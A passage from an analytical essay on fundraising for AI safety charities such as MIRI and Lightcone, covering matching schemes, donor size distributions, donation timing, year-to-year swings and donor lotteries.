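MIRI received 64 qualifying gifts totalling 147.751 ether. The runner-up, the Lupus Foundation, received 22 totalling 23.851 ether. If all of a charity's gifts were the same size, its score under the formula would be the number of gifts multiplied by their total, which gives about 9,456 for MIRI and 525 for the Lupus Foundation. MIRI had nearly three times as many gifts and just over six times as much money, so its score would be about 18 times as high. The real gifts varied in size, and WeTrust may have used a slightly different version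 of the formula, but this difference in scores is enough to explain how one of the 18 charities took over 91% of the matching money. MIRI would also have come first under an ordinary match, but with a smaller share.

WeTrust apparently didn't pay out the whole pool. At the exchange rate MIRI quoted, 91% of 500 ether would have been worth about $48,000, but MIRI received just over $31,000 from the campaign, including the donations. If WeTrust kept whatever it didn't pay out, as seems likely, some of MIRI's match may have been money that no charity would otherwise have received, and some may have been money that the formula would otherwise have given to the other seventeen charities.

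The rule favours charities with many donors, so one donor can exploit it by posing as many. Someone who splits $100 across a hundred accounts looks the same as a hundred people giving a dollar each. Buterin and colleagues assume that the sponsor can tell people apart, which is hard with anonymous cryptocurrency accounts. Real donors can also exploit the rule by cooperating. Suppose two donors have $200 each and different favourite charities. If each gives only to their own favourite, both charities end up with $200. If each gives $100 to both, each charity gets (10 + 10)² = $400, twice as much for the same donations.

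MIRI's supporters cooperated in a milder way. MIRI told them that gifts of the minimum, 0.1 ether or about $11, would raise the matching rate for everyone else's larger gifts. One supporter later recalled giving something like $80 because somebody at MIRI had said that this amount, and not much more or less, would get an excellent multiplier. Effective altruists afterwards disagreed about whether to call this collusion, which in game theory covers any coordination that a model leaves out, or simply promotion. Nobody suggested that MIRI had broken a rule or deceived anyone. WeTrust had counted donors to measure how widely people supported each charity, but the count partly measured how well MIRI had explained the formula to its readers.

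### Poker players and employers

Double Up Drive supplied about two-thirds of MIRI's matching money in 2018. Dan Smith, a professional poker player, had started it a few years earlier with a drive that raised $125,000. The sponsors were mostly people who had won money at games. Card Player's *Poker Pro Dan Smith Raises $1.7M In Charity Drive* reported that in the third year Smith chose the ten charities himself and put up $175,000, while Martin Crowley gave $525,000 and his brother Tom gave $500,000. The Crowleys played fantasy sports for money.

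The 2018 drive opened with $940,000 to match donations to eight charities working on problems such as malaria and poverty. A separate pool of $200,000, backed by the poker player Aaron Merchak, covered only MIRI and Raising for Effective Giving, the organisation that administered the drive. More sponsors joined during December, and Tom Crowley added $1.127 million after winning a fantasy sports championship. Donors used up the enlarged pool of $2.417 million a day before the deadline, and Martin Crowley then matched everything that came in on the last day.

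The original $200,000 was a weak match for a donor who cared about AI safety, because Merchak had set it aside for two organisations and might well have given MIRI any part its donors left unclaimed. But MIRI received $229,000, so at least $29,000 must have come from other sponsors. The most likely source is Martin Crowley's last-day offer, since MIRI singled out Crowley and Merchak for matching its donors' gifts. Crowley's offer had no announced cap, so a gift to MIRI on the last day didn't use up money that another charity's donors could have claimed. It is less clear what Crowley would otherwise have done with the money. He and his brother gave large sums to these drives year after year, and they might have found another way to give it to the same charities.

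Losing Double Up Drive's match probably hurt MIRI's 2019 fundraising. MIRI had one matching opportunity that year, Facebook's, compared with three in 2018, and it listed this among several possible reasons for its weaker campaign. Double Up Drive's $229,000 equals about two-thirds of the fall in MIRI's total from 2018 to 2019.

Employer matching gets less attention because it involves no race and no formula. When an employee gives to a charity, the company gives the same amount, usually up to a yearly limit. One employer of Buterin and colleagues, for instance, matched up to $15,000 per person. The employee chooses the charity, and the company generally keeps any allowance the employee doesn't use. Employer matching is therefore the strongest of the four matches and the least open to the complaint that matching takes money from other charities, unless the company has a fixed budget for the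 scheme.

An employer match can still be worth less than it seems. An employee who always uses the full allowance has to take matching money from one charity to give it to another. If they think their usual charity does 80% as much good per dollar as MIRI, moving $15,000 of matching money to MIRI is equivalent to giving MIRI an extra $3,000. The match fully doubles a donation only if the donor would otherwise have left that allowance unused, so reminding donors to check with their employer is probably a better use of a charity's time than teaching them to click quickly.

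### What remains in 2026

Donors can still get matching from employers that offer it, but the big open matching pools have mostly gone or no longer suit large donors. On 1 December 2026, PayPal began a £1 million match for UK charities, which lasts until the end of the month or until the money runs out. The match is limited to £250 per donor and £10,000 per charity (Lake, 2026, *PayPal pledges £1 million Giving Tuesday match funding for UK charities*). A British safety group could receive the full £10,000 if forty donors each gave £250. That would help a small organisation, but it would cover only a fraction of the cost of one researcher.

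Quadratic funding has spread, though mainly among software projects. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) reports that Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform, adopted it soon after the WeTrust experiment for rounds that usually share $50,000 to $200,000 among projects it has vetted. In 2026 the Tor Project, which makes software for anonymous browsing, helped launch a round for ten internet-freedom projects. One of the ten, OONI, lists several cryptocurrency organisations among the matching pool's funders. An AI safety group would need a sponsor to include it in a round like this.

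Double Up Drive had raised more than $29 million after ten years, according to the Wikipedia article *Dan Smith (poker player)*, but it was not involved in MIRI's most recent appeal. All the matching money MIRI counted in its 2025 total came from SFF.

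## Donors by size of gift

The other $1.8 million of MIRI's 2025 total came from what MIRI called "small donors", although about 50 of them gave roughly $5,000 or more. Charities usually divide donors into narrower groups than this when deciding how to treat them, a practice fundraisers call donor segmentation.

Organisations treat small and large donors differently mainly because of the cost of staff time. If an hour of staff time costs $100, an hour-long phone call uses up half of a $200 gift but only 0.5% of a $20,000 one. Most people who answer an appeal therefore get a web page with a progress bar and a donate button, and staff save private conversations for people who might give a lot.

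### What donors get at each level

Lightcone rewards donors openly by size of gift. In its December 2025 appeal it offered:

| Gift | Recognition |
|---|---|
| More than $1,000 | A limited-edition T-shirt and a place on LessWrong's donor leaderboard |
| More than $2,000 | A personalised plaque at Lighthaven |
| More than $20,000 | The donor's name on a meeting room, gazebo or similar structure |
| Larger gifts | The donor's name on a lecture hall or a whole area of the campus |

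Lightcone Infrastructure named Lighthaven's north-west gardens the Drethelin Gardens after a LessWrong user who opened its 2024–25 campaign with $150,000. Habryka wrote during that campaign that he had cared so much about scale that he had neglected his relationships with all but the very largest donors. Lightcone offers T-shirts and plaques partly to correct this. Someone who gives $600 gets neither, but can leave a message on Lightcone's Every.org donation page, as one such donor did.

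MIRI recognises donors more simply. After its 2025 campaign, it thanked those who gave about $5,000 or more and named 18 of them. In 2019 it had instead named nine people who got up early for Facebook's match, recognising effort more than wealth. Three of those nine are also among the 18.

It isn't clear how much these donors care about recognition. Rowe once raised money for an animal shelter, where he would spend a year courting one person for a minor gift. When he moved to effective altruism, he was struck that people gave large parts of their income without asking for recognition. They wanted evidence that the work was succeeding.

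Small donors can use a public forum to get some of the information that large donors get in private. When a reader who was considering a donation asked what Lighthaven's upkeep paid for, Lightcone replied by publishing its detailed budget for 2025, which everyone else could read too.

Fixed costs still take a larger share of small gifts. In a discussion of how British donors could get tax relief on gifts to Lightcone, someone quoted an intermediary's fees of 4% on gifts up to $15,000, falling to 2% from $50,000, with a minimum of $250. That minimum is a quarter of a $1,000 gift, the smallest allowed.

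People with much more to give can get help choosing a charity. Staff at Open Philanthropy have invited donors of $500,000 a year or more to work with them, and another notice put the figure at $250,000. *Advisors for Smaller Major Donors?* discusses the options for people below that level. It describes one mostly self-service platform where donors read detailed proposals and question applicants in public comments.

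### What MIRI's donors gave

MIRI's figures for 2025 give these averages:

| Group | Donors | Share of money | Total | Mean gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning | 155 | 62% | $1.12M | $7,200 |
| New | 195 | 38% | $0.68M | $3,500 |
| All | 350 | 100% | $1.80M | $5,150 |

On average, returning donors gave about twice as much as new ones, but the means are a poor guide to what a typical donor in either group gave. About 300 of the 350 donors, or six in seven, gave less than roughly $5,000, and so less than the overall mean.

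One large gift can also greatly change a group's mean. If a single new donor had given $400,000 (an invented figure), the other 194 would have averaged about $1,500. The figures also don't show how much the top 50 donors gave in total. If the 300 smaller donors gave almost $1.5 million between them, which is possible, the top 50 gave about $300,000. If the smaller donors averaged $500 each, the top 50 gave $1.65 million, or 92% of the money.

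MIRI also counts all its anonymous donors as one person. If 40 people gave anonymously, the campaign had 389 donors and a mean of $4,600. Pooling anonymous donors also makes their donations look like a single large gift in one of the two groups. The total includes employers' matching, which raises the mean further.

Pooling anonymous donors makes it harder to compare years. MIRI reported 348 donors in 2018 and 259 in 2019, but many more donors were anonymous in 2019, perhaps because of new privacy laws in Europe and California. Some of the apparent drop may be people who still gave but withheld their names.

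According to MIRI's 2019 review, one to four large donors strongly affect each campaign's total, and many of them give only once or occasionally. In 2019 MIRI received no gift above $100,000 and only two above $50,000. In 2017 it had received one of $763,970, which was 31% of that campaign's total. A gift of that size in 2019 would have taken MIRI well past its $1 million target. A campaign's total is therefore a poor measure of how many people support an organisation.

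### GiveWell's breakdown

GiveWell, a much larger organisation, reports the same pattern in more detail. Its *Metrics Report 2025* divides the identified donors who gave through GiveWell between February 2025 and January 2026 into six groups. The percentages and means below exclude $18.9 million from anonymous donors.

| Gifts in the year | Donors | Share of donors | Share of money | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
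| $1 million or more | 39 | 0.1% | 75.4% | $9.2M |
| $100,000–$999,999 | 176 | 0.5% | 8.3% | $226,000 |
| $10,000–$99,999 | 1,927 | 5.5% | 9.5% | $23,400 |
| $1,000–$9,999 | 9,703 | 27.6% | 5.6% | $2,700 |
| $100–$999 | 16,187 | 46.1% | 1.2% | $350 |
| Under $100 | 7,066 | 20.1% | 0.1% | $37 |

These donors gave a mean of about $13,600 each, but the median donor gave between $100 and $999. The two-thirds who gave less than $1,000 supplied just over 1% of the money.

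GiveWell's 39 largest donors make it a poor model for a campaign like MIRI's, which raised less than $2 million in total. Without them, GiveWell's mean donation falls to about $3,300, donors of $10,000 or more account for 72% of the money, and donors of less than $1,000 account for 5%. This distribution is probably closer to that of a safety group with a loyal following, though GiveWell raises money for global health and appeals to a much wider public.

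GiveWell has come to rely more on its largest donors. Between 2021 and 2025, the number of people giving less than $1,000 fell by a quarter, while the share of identified money from donors of $1 million or more rose from 54% to 75%.

New donors supplied 7% of GiveWell's money from individuals in 2025, compared with 38% of MIRI's. But GiveWell raises money continuously and its figure covers a whole year, whereas MIRI was running its first campaign in six years, soon after publishing a bestseller.

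GiveWell accepts no more than 20% of its operating budget from any one source, to limit its dependence on that source. Even so, it reported that its 14 largest individual donors and Open Philanthropy together provided 66% of its operating funding in 2019. The same rule would let MIRI take up to $1.6 million a year from each donor on a budget of $8 million.

### Two progress bars

In the Arbital discussion about milestones, Andreev suggested separate targets for people giving up to $1,000 and people giving more. Suppose a safety group wants $1 million and expects 5% of it, or $50,000, from gifts below $1,000, which is GiveWell's share when its 39 largest donors are excluded. A $200 gift would fill 0.02% of a single $1 million progress bar, too little to notice, but 0.4% of a separate $50,000 bar, so a few dozen such gifts would visibly move it.

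Separate bars would also keep the largest donors from determining how the campaign looks to everyone else. Bensinger expected them to take longer to decide, so a single bar may sit almost empty for weeks while hundreds of people give. One large gift can fill most of the bar and make small gifts seem unnecessary.

But small donors can also see from the second bar that the group expects them to provide a twentieth of the money. That is honest, and some will conclude that they needn't give. The dividing line also makes some larger gifts look less important than smaller ones. A $900 gift fills 1.8% of the small donors' bar, while a $1,500 gift fills less than 0.2% of the other, about an eleventh as much. Someone giving $1,500 has more in common with the person giving $900 than with the person giving $100,000.

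The group can spend money from either bar on the same things. If small donors fill their bar while the other is half full, the group is still $475,000 short, so reaching the small-donor target would mean very little. Bensinger made the same objection to easy milestones in general.

A target for the number of donors would avoid some of these problems. If the goal is 500 supporters, a $50 gift counts as much as a $50,000 one. The number of donors also measures breadth of support, which the total raised doesn't. But people could meet the target by giving a dollar each.

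The American public-support test counts each private donor's gifts only up to 2% of a charity's total support, so small gifts can sometimes help a charity pass when large ones can't. Carl Shulman (2016), in *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin*, suggests that a charity close to failing the test would be a good case for a legitimate match, in which a large donor matches only donors below that limit. A separate progress bar for those smaller gifts would then measure something the charity needed. In their latest campaigns, MIRI and Lightcone each showed a single bar for gifts of every size.

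### Whether small gifts matter beside billions

*What Role Do Small-to-Medium Donors Play In the Future of Effective Altruism* raised the fear that large foundations would make ordinary donors redundant. A rich foundation can back risky projects that might do an enormous amount of good, while individuals have to rely on better-tested ones. People who had chosen careers to earn money and give it away might find their contributions had become negligible.

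Benjamin Todd (2021), in *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact*, responded to the worry that small gifts no longer mattered once donors had committed about $50 billion to effective altruism. He argued that the total matters less than how much good the next dollar does. Open Philanthropy believed that the last dollars given through GiveWell had been about ten times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, and expected that figure to fall to seven or eight. GiveWell was unsure whether it would be nearer five or eight. Todd called a 30% fall, from ten to seven, modest because a gift would still do a lot of good.

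Todd then considers a $1,000 gift to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group to which Open Philanthropy had recently given $11 million. The group may end up with $1,000 more, in which case the gift does about as much good as the last $1,000 of Open Philanthropy's grant. Or Open Philanthropy may give the group $1,000 less and spend that money on another project that it thinks is about as good. Either way, the small donor does roughly as much good per dollar as a foundation with full-time researchers, without doing any research.

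This works only for a donor who trusts the foundation's judgement, and only at a charity the foundation supports. Good Ventures had stopped funding Lightcone before Lightcone's recent appeals, so a gift there was more likely to expand Lightcone's budget than to save Good Ventures money. The donor had to judge whether Lightcone's extra work was worth paying for.

Todd thought small donors could sometimes do better than foundations. They can give to political campaigns that limit each donor to about $5,000, help people they know personally, and pay for projects too small to justify a grantmaker's time. They also provide some insurance in case the large donors disappear. He named the new FTX Foundation as one of them, and FTX collapsed about a year later.

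One reader, NunoSempere, found the article too comforting and wanted a more anxious one about the likelihood that individuals would provide little of the total impact. Todd could still be right about the value of each dollar, even if individuals provide little of the total. If everyone who gave GiveWell less than $1,000 in 2025 had kept their money, GiveWell would have lost only about $6 million out of $496 million, but that $6 million buys as much as any other $6 million. Someone choosing a career has more reason to care about the total, and Todd urged people who were earning to give to consider jobs where they might do even more good.

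Some donors decide how much to give without estimating the effect of their own gift. One LessWrong user gave Lightcone $3,000, choosing an amount that would give the site reasonable funding if every user followed a similar policy. This donor thought larger sums might be better spent on other causes.

### Donor lotteries

Shulman had made a similar argument from funging five years before Todd. He argued that donors who think Open Philanthropy chooses better than they do can give to one of its grantees and ask Open Philanthropy by email to cut its own grant by the same amount. He treated this as the least a small donor should achieve, and proposed the donor lottery as a way to do better.

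Suppose 100 people each put $1,000 into a pool, and a random draw picks one of them to decide where the whole $100,000 goes. Each has a 1% chance of winning. Nobody can keep the money, because it sits in a donor-advised fund, an account from which the winner recommends grants to charities.

Suppose that 50 hours of research would let any entrant find a charity 30% better than their usual choice. For someone giving $1,000 alone, the research adds as much good as another $300, which is a poor return on more than a week's work. For the winner, who directs $100,000, it adds as much as another $30,000. Before the draw, each entrant has a 1% chance of winning, so they can expect to do as much good as a $1,300 gift to their usual charity (1% of $130,000), for an average of half an hour's work.

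Entrants don't need to trust each other, even though someone with poor judgement may win. Each person's chance of directing the pool is proportional to their contribution, so on average they direct as much money as they put in. A winner who learns nothing useful can still give to their usual charity. Entrants do have to accept a 99% chance of directing nothing, which is why Shulman addresses donors who care only about the average result.

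The AI researcher Paul Christiano ran a donor lottery in 2016 at Shulman's suggestion, and some staff of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy took part. Shulman thought the best amount for a donor to have to give was between $100,000 and $100 million, and advised winners to consider entering a larger lottery.

Shulman had several reasons to think that donors of this size could outdo a foundation with $10 billion. The larger foundation has to keep giving after it has paid for the best projects. If the benefits of a field grow with the logarithm of its funding, a tenfold increase makes the next dollar 90% less valuable. A large foundation also has more to lose from a controversial grant, which may harm its work in other fields. Finally, he estimated that Open Philanthropy was giving away more than $1,000 for every hour its staff worked, whereas a lottery winner who spent 200 hours deciding how to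 give $100,000 would be giving away $500 an hour.

A lottery may be less attractive to the charities. If 100 of a safety group's supporters each put their usual $1,000 into one, the group gets $100,000 if the winner chooses it and nothing otherwise. The money may be better spent on average, but each charity's income becomes less predictable, and an organisation whose campaigns already depend on one to four people comes to depend on another large donor.

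### The case for a broad base

Rowe wants funding to come from many people who each make their own decisions. He thinks this would make charities less fragile and spread power. Effective altruists disagree for good reasons about animals, poverty and AI, and he thinks donations from thousands of them would reflect those disagreements better than grants from a few foundations. He calculates that 5,000 more people each giving $20,000 a year would add $100 million annually.

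Such a system would be only partly democratic, since someone who gives $20,000 would still have forty times the influence of someone who gives $500. Rowe also admits that the old emphasis on earning to give had a drawback, because after he pledged to donate, he began to measure some of his own worth by his income.

His best example of a small gift comes from his own animal-welfare group. Its first substantial donation, about $500, let it buy supplies or hire a contractor, and turned a side project into something more like an organisation. More donors followed, then a $40,000 grant from EA Funds, and the group hired its first staff. MIRI, with a budget of $8 million a year, spends $500 in about half an hour. Small donors who want to see a difference are therefore better off giving to small recipients, though many of those will fail.

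### Who counts as a medium donor

Todd's article originally described people giving $200,000 to $2 million a year as "medium" donors and encouraged them to spend a day or two each month finding new projects. jared m objected that $2 million was probably close to the top of the range of donors. Someone who feels real financial anxiety about giving a few thousand dollars might wonder whether they counted as "extra-small" and lose some of the pleasure that would have led them to give again. The label could therefore discourage small donors, whom the article was meant to encourage.

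One commenter pointed out that Todd never used the term again and could have just given the amounts, though the commenter was happy with "medium". Todd's text now gives a range of $100,000 to $2 million, without a label.

GiveWell's figures partly support both sides. Only 0.6% of its identified donors gave $100,000 or more in 2025, so $200,000 is exceptionally large compared with what most people give. But most of the money came from gifts of over $1 million, so a fundraiser planning a budget may well see $200,000 as medium. Someone who gives $10,000 is a large donor by Andreev's dividing line, mid-sized by Rowe's and small by Todd's. Fundraisers can avoid this problem by stating the sums in their appeals, so that donors can see which parts apply to them.

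## When the money arrives and why totals vary

About a third of what donors gave to MIRI's 2025 campaign arrived on the last day. The campaign opened on 1 December and closed at midnight on the 31st, and the figures published by MIRI divide the month as follows:

| Period | Donations | Average per day | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–24 December | $514,853 | $21,000 | 29% |
| 25–30 December | $705,157 | $118,000 | 39% |
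| 31 December | $582,427 | $582,000 | 32% |

Some campaigns also get a burst of donations near the start, when loyal supporters see the appeal or a first-come match opens. MIRI raised a fifth of its 2019 total in one minute on Giving Tuesday, and Lightcone's 2024–25 campaign opened with a $150,000 gift. Donations then slow, because the keenest donors have already given and the others have no reason to hurry.

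A late rush of donations makes planning harder. In its appeal, MIRI said it didn't know whether it would hire one or two more communications staff or many more, partly because of the budget. With a week left in the fundraiser, it knew little more than it had at the start.

### Why a straight line fails

Shortly before Christmas, MIRI's fundraising counter stood at $547,024. Half of that was matching money, so donors had given about $273,000. A LessWrong commenter forecast that donations would reach roughly $368,000 by the end of the year, apparently by assuming they would continue at the average rate of the campaign's first 23 days. MIRI would then lose more than $1.2 million of its match, which the commenter called "borderline catastrophic". Donors ended up giving nearly five times the $368,000 forecast.

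Part of the error came from the counter. MIRI's first tally in January was just over $1.6 million, and it rose to $1.8 million after MIRI added late cheques, employers' matching and grants from donor-advised funds. The counter probably missed some of the early money too. But even with MIRI's corrected figure of $514,853 for the first 24 days, a straight-line projection to 31 days gives about $665,000, which is 37% of the real total.

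The commenter admitted that the extrapolation was naive. It assumes that money arrives evenly, in which case 77% of the total would have arrived by the end of 24 December. The true share was 29%. A better forecast divides the money received so far by the share that had arrived by the same date in earlier campaigns.

The share of the total that arrives by Christmas varies a lot. By 27 December 2017, MIRI (2017) had passed its top target of $1.25 million, half of what it would finally raise, and a gift of $763,970 was still to come. A future campaign that has received $300,000 by Christmas will raise about $1 million if that is 29% of its final total, but $600,000 if it is half.

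A slow start is also poor evidence that donors have lost faith. When a LessWrong reader drew that conclusion about an appeal by CFAR, the rationality-training group, someone at CFAR replied that much of the money often comes at the end and that a few large gifts had made up much of the previous year's total.

### Why donors wait

American donors who itemise their deductions can subtract a gift from their taxable income for the calendar year in which they make it. A gift on 31 December counts for the same year as one in March, and by late December donors know what they have earned. If they give on 1 January instead, they get the deduction a year later.

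Matching offers add their own deadlines. MIRI's donors had to give by 31 December for SFF to match their donations, so the match and the tax year ended together. The poker players' Double Up Drive in 2018 ended on 29 December, and MIRI describes a "whirlwind of donations" in its last few days, although the tax year alone gave donors no reason to give by that date. Other matches end at a different time from the tax year, such as AI Safety Camp's SFF match, which ran until 31 March 2026.

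Donors may also wait to see what others do. One reader of the LessWrong discussion guessed that MIRI had funders ready to step in if the campaign failed, and anyone who believed this had less reason to give early. But a low total can bring in money. The commenter who made the gloomy forecast gave about $1,000 and publicised the appeal on Twitter, so the forecast, which proved too low, may have slightly raised the total.

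MIRI's summer 2015 campaign had no matching donor and no tax deadline. About 63% of its money had arrived by 7 August, roughly halfway through. Donors could watch each other as easily that summer as in December, so the deadlines are probably the main cause of the December rush. This is only one campaign, though, and a few large early gifts could have produced the same pattern.

### Comparing one year with another

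MIRI's totals are misleading if they include matching money. The table below counts employers' matching as gifts because MIRI doesn't always report it separately. The 2018 split between gifts and matching is an estimate based on matching's 37% share of the total.

| Campaign | Total | Gifts | Other matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.50M | $2.20M | $0.30M |
| 2018 | $0.95M | $0.66M | $0.29M |
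| 2019 | $0.60M | $0.56M | $0.05M |
| 2025 | $3.40M | $1.80M | $1.60M |

MIRI calls the 2025 campaign its largest ever. That is true of the total, but donors themselves gave about $400,000 more in 2017, even without adjusting for inflation.

MIRI listed several possible reasons why its 2019 campaign missed its $1 million target, but said it didn't know how much each had contributed. The published figures can narrow them down a little.

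### Cryptocurrency

MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) credits that year's record income to Open Philanthropy and to cryptocurrency holders. According to MIRI, 66% of the money in the December 2017 campaign came in cryptocurrency. That is about $1.65 million, or $1.35 million without the match, which the poker players also paid in cryptocurrency. By the end of 2018, cryptocurrency prices had fallen sharply, and holders gave only about $57,000, or 6% of the total. The drop in their gifts accounts for some 84% of the fall in gifts between the two years.

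Cryptocurrency can't explain much of the further fall in 2019. MIRI's total dropped by $351,000, and even if cryptocurrency holders had given nothing that year, that would have accounted for only $57,000 of the drop. Ether was also no cheaper in December 2019 than a year earlier.

Some donors had told MIRI they were waiting for a better ether price before giving again. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) describes two gifts from earlier supporters in May 2021, when prices were far higher. An anonymous investor who had given $1.01 million in ether in 2017 gave tokens that MIRI sold for $15.6 million. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, gave 1,050 ether worth $4.38 million, which would have been worth about $111,000 at the price in late November 2018.

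The two gifts together were eight times as large as the 2017 campaign, and neither was part of a public appeal. The anonymous donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2021 to 2024, so the gift could cover a third to nearly half of its costs. MIRI (2024) says it had run no formal campaign since 2019 because of the large gifts of 2020 and 2021 and its reduced research plans.

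Buterin's gifts that month began with a publicity stunt. The creators of joke currencies such as SHIB had sent him huge quantities, assuming he would never sell them, according to *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to Donate*. He gave some of his SHIB to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI and other large-scale risks. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026) reports that he expected the institute to be able to sell only a small part. It reportedly converted about $500 million worth, which no fundraiser could have budgeted for.

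Cryptocurrency prices fell again in late 2025, and MIRI suspects that this reduced its donations. Its donors still gave more than three times as much as in 2019. Even after the fall, Bitcoin was worth roughly twelve times its price at the end of 2019, so people who had held it since then were much richer. MIRI hasn't said how much of the 2025 money came from them.

### A few large donors

Two people, Buterin and Christian Calderon, gave $1.13 million of the $1.35 million in cryptocurrency gifts in 2017. The fall in 2018 may therefore have more to do with their decisions than with how donors in general respond to prices.

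When a few donors give much of the money, chance can change the total a lot. Suppose an organisation's ordinary supporters reliably give $500,000 a year, and four rich supporters each have an independent one-in-four chance of giving another $500,000. The average total is $1 million, but there is a 32% chance that none of the four gives, which leaves $500,000, and a 26% chance that at least two do, which brings the total to $1.5 million or more. The organisation's income could triple or fall by two-thirds from one year to the next without any change in how people regard it.

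MIRI's figures fit this explanation well. In 2019 it received no gift above $100,000, whereas in January 2026 two donors gave a total of $12.9 million, seven times as much as all the December donors combined.

### Matches and taxes

Most of the fall in MIRI's 2019 total came from losing the Double Up Drive's match. MIRI also suggested that some supporters give less of their own money when there are fewer matches to claim. Gifts did fall by about $107,000, but the other explanations could also account for that.

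The 2025 campaign offers slightly better evidence that a match influences donors. MIRI's first count was just over $1.6 million, almost exactly the amount needed to claim all of SFF's money. We would expect this if donors were watching the total and trying to fill the match, though it could be a coincidence.

A change to American tax law in 2018 raised the standard deduction for a single person from $6,350 to $12,000. This gave many donors a reason to combine several years' gifts into one. A donor with $8,000 of other deductions who gives $5,000 every year can deduct $13,000 a year, only $1,000 more than the standard amount. If the same person gives $10,000 every second year, they can deduct $6,000 more than the standard amount over two years, instead of $2,000 more.

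If many of MIRI's supporters had done this, the number of donors should have dropped in the years they skipped. The number barely changed in the first year of the new law, from 358 to 348. The drop to 259 in 2019 is hard to interpret, because more donors were anonymous that year. MIRI wondered whether to run future campaigns across the new year so that donors could choose which tax year to use. Lightcone's campaigns run across the new year, but MIRI's 2025 campaign still ended on 31 December.

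A tax change may also have helped MIRI in 2025. From January 2026, Americans who itemise can no longer deduct the part of their giving that falls below 0.5% of their income, so some had a reason to give in 2025 instead. If they did, some of the money raised in December 2025 would otherwise have arrived in 2026.

### Donors who changed jobs or gave early

MIRI also noted that some supporters had stopped earning to give and taken jobs working directly on the problems they cared about. If this mattered much, MIRI should have lost regular donors who gave moderate amounts. In 2017, 42 people gave between $5,000 and $50,000 each, for a total of $631,595. In 2019, MIRI received two gifts above $50,000, and everyone else together can't have given more than about $455,000. Donors in the $5,000 to $50,000 range therefore gave at least $177,000 less than in 2017.

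That fits the explanation about careers, but up to about $160,000 of the 2017 money was cryptocurrency from donors MIRI didn't name, so changes in cryptocurrency prices might explain most of this minimum fall. Secrecy about MIRI's research also put some donors off, and others may have thought its larger budget left less need for their money. To test the explanation about careers, MIRI would have to check how many of its lapsed donors had changed jobs.

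MIRI may have brought some gifts forward by leaning towards "now" when supporters asked whether to give now or later. That would explain why a high total in 2017 was followed by two lower ones, but so would the fall in cryptocurrency prices. Records of individual donors could settle the question by showing whether the people who gave unusually large sums in 2017 and 2018 gave less in 2019.

Many of the old supporters who stayed away from MIRI in 2019 had come back by 2025. Returning donors gave twice as much in 2025 as all donors had given in 2019, and new donors also gave more than the 2019 total. MIRI's bestselling book and wider public concern about AI are the obvious explanations for the new donors, although MIRI hasn't published a survey of why they gave.

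### The next volatile asset

The stock market is a growing predictor of giving to American charities in general, according to the researcher Jon Bergdoll, quoted in *Donors gave U.S. charities $617 billion in 2025* (Childress, 2026). He expects the market's unpredictability to spread to donations.

Shares in AI companies may come to matter to AI safety groups as cryptocurrency once did. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. If the share price fell by 80%, a gift planned at $1 million would be worth $200,000. Chen asked several people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about that much of their value within two years, and one answered that Claude's estimate was 10% and their own would be higher, if anything.

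### Giving season

Many charities run appeals during the same few weeks because they share fundraising events. Giving Tuesday, which fell on 1 December in 2026, is by far the largest. Its organiser, GivingTuesday (2026), estimates that 43 million Americans took part and that donations reached $4.4 billion. That was 9% more than in 2025, according to the Associated Press's *Americans gave $4.4B on GivingTuesday as participation rose* (2026). Facebook no longer offers its large match, so AI safety groups gain little from the exact day, but it still gives them an occasion to ask for donations.

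In *Giving Tuesday*, Mowshowitz (2026) used the day to publish an appeal for $650,000 by Balsa Research, a policy group he works with that is trying to change American shipping law. He also recommended some other charities, but he hadn't had time to update his long annual guide to non-profits. Small AI safety groups that relied on the guide to reach donors may reach fewer without the update.

In 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, held a marginal funding week, in which charities explained what they would do with extra money. It then held a donation election, in which Forum users could pay into a fund and vote on which charities should receive it. Only people who had an account before *Giving Season 2025 Announcement* (2025) appeared could vote, so that nobody could create accounts to get extra votes.

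The sums are small. *Donation Election 2025 Winners* (2025) reports that 314 people voted and 44 donated. The fund paid about $15,200 to three winners: an animal welfare fund, a charity that helps farmed shrimp, and the Against Malaria Foundation. The 2023 fund paid nearly $35,000. The organisers added a little matching money, but *Donation Election Fund* warns that the matching money would run out quickly, so a $20 gift probably wouldn't really add $40.

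*Meet the Candidates* (2025) lists three candidates under AI safety: Apart Research, Forethought and MATS, which trains new safety researchers. None of them won. The whole fund would have covered one of Apart's $12,500 hackathons or a little over a third of the cost of one extra MATS fellow. It was 0.4% of the amount Forethought wanted.

No organisation that works mainly on AI safety won in 2023 or 2024 either. The voting method probably doesn't explain this, at least in 2024. A reader of *2024 Donation Election Results* (2024) complained that the count could eliminate widely liked candidates too early, but found the same three winners after counting every preference. The election is probably most useful to an AI safety group as a chance to present its plans to people who are about to donate.

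Manifund takes donations all year. Lightcone's experience there suggests how much a deadline and a sustained campaign may add. It asked for $1 million on Manifund, and the page was still open with $82,005 raised. Its campaign in the winter of 2024–25 raised about 25 times as much. Lightcone was also at risk of closing during that campaign, which had a prominent place on LessWrong, so the timing explains only part of the difference.

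Year-round funding still suits groups that can't wait for December, since a group that runs short in March gets little help from donors who decide on 31 December. Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that the time left to slow AI down is probably short and that more money would help grassroots groups within weeks.

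## How large funders shape public appeals

When two rich donors both want a project funded, each is better off if the other pays. Organisations often run public campaigns because of how large donors settle who pays, or because one of them has stopped paying.

### Two donors and a $1 million gap

Suppose a safety group needs $1 million. Two donors, Erin and Frank, each think its work would do as much good as $1.5 million given to their next-best charity. If both are willing to give, they split the cost. The table shows what each gains, in millions of dollars' worth of good, after subtracting what they pay.

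| | Frank gives | Frank waits |
|---|---|---|
| Erin gives | Erin 1.0, Frank 1.0 | Erin 0.5, Frank 1.5 |
| Erin waits | Erin 1.5, Frank 0.5 | Erin 0, Frank 0 |

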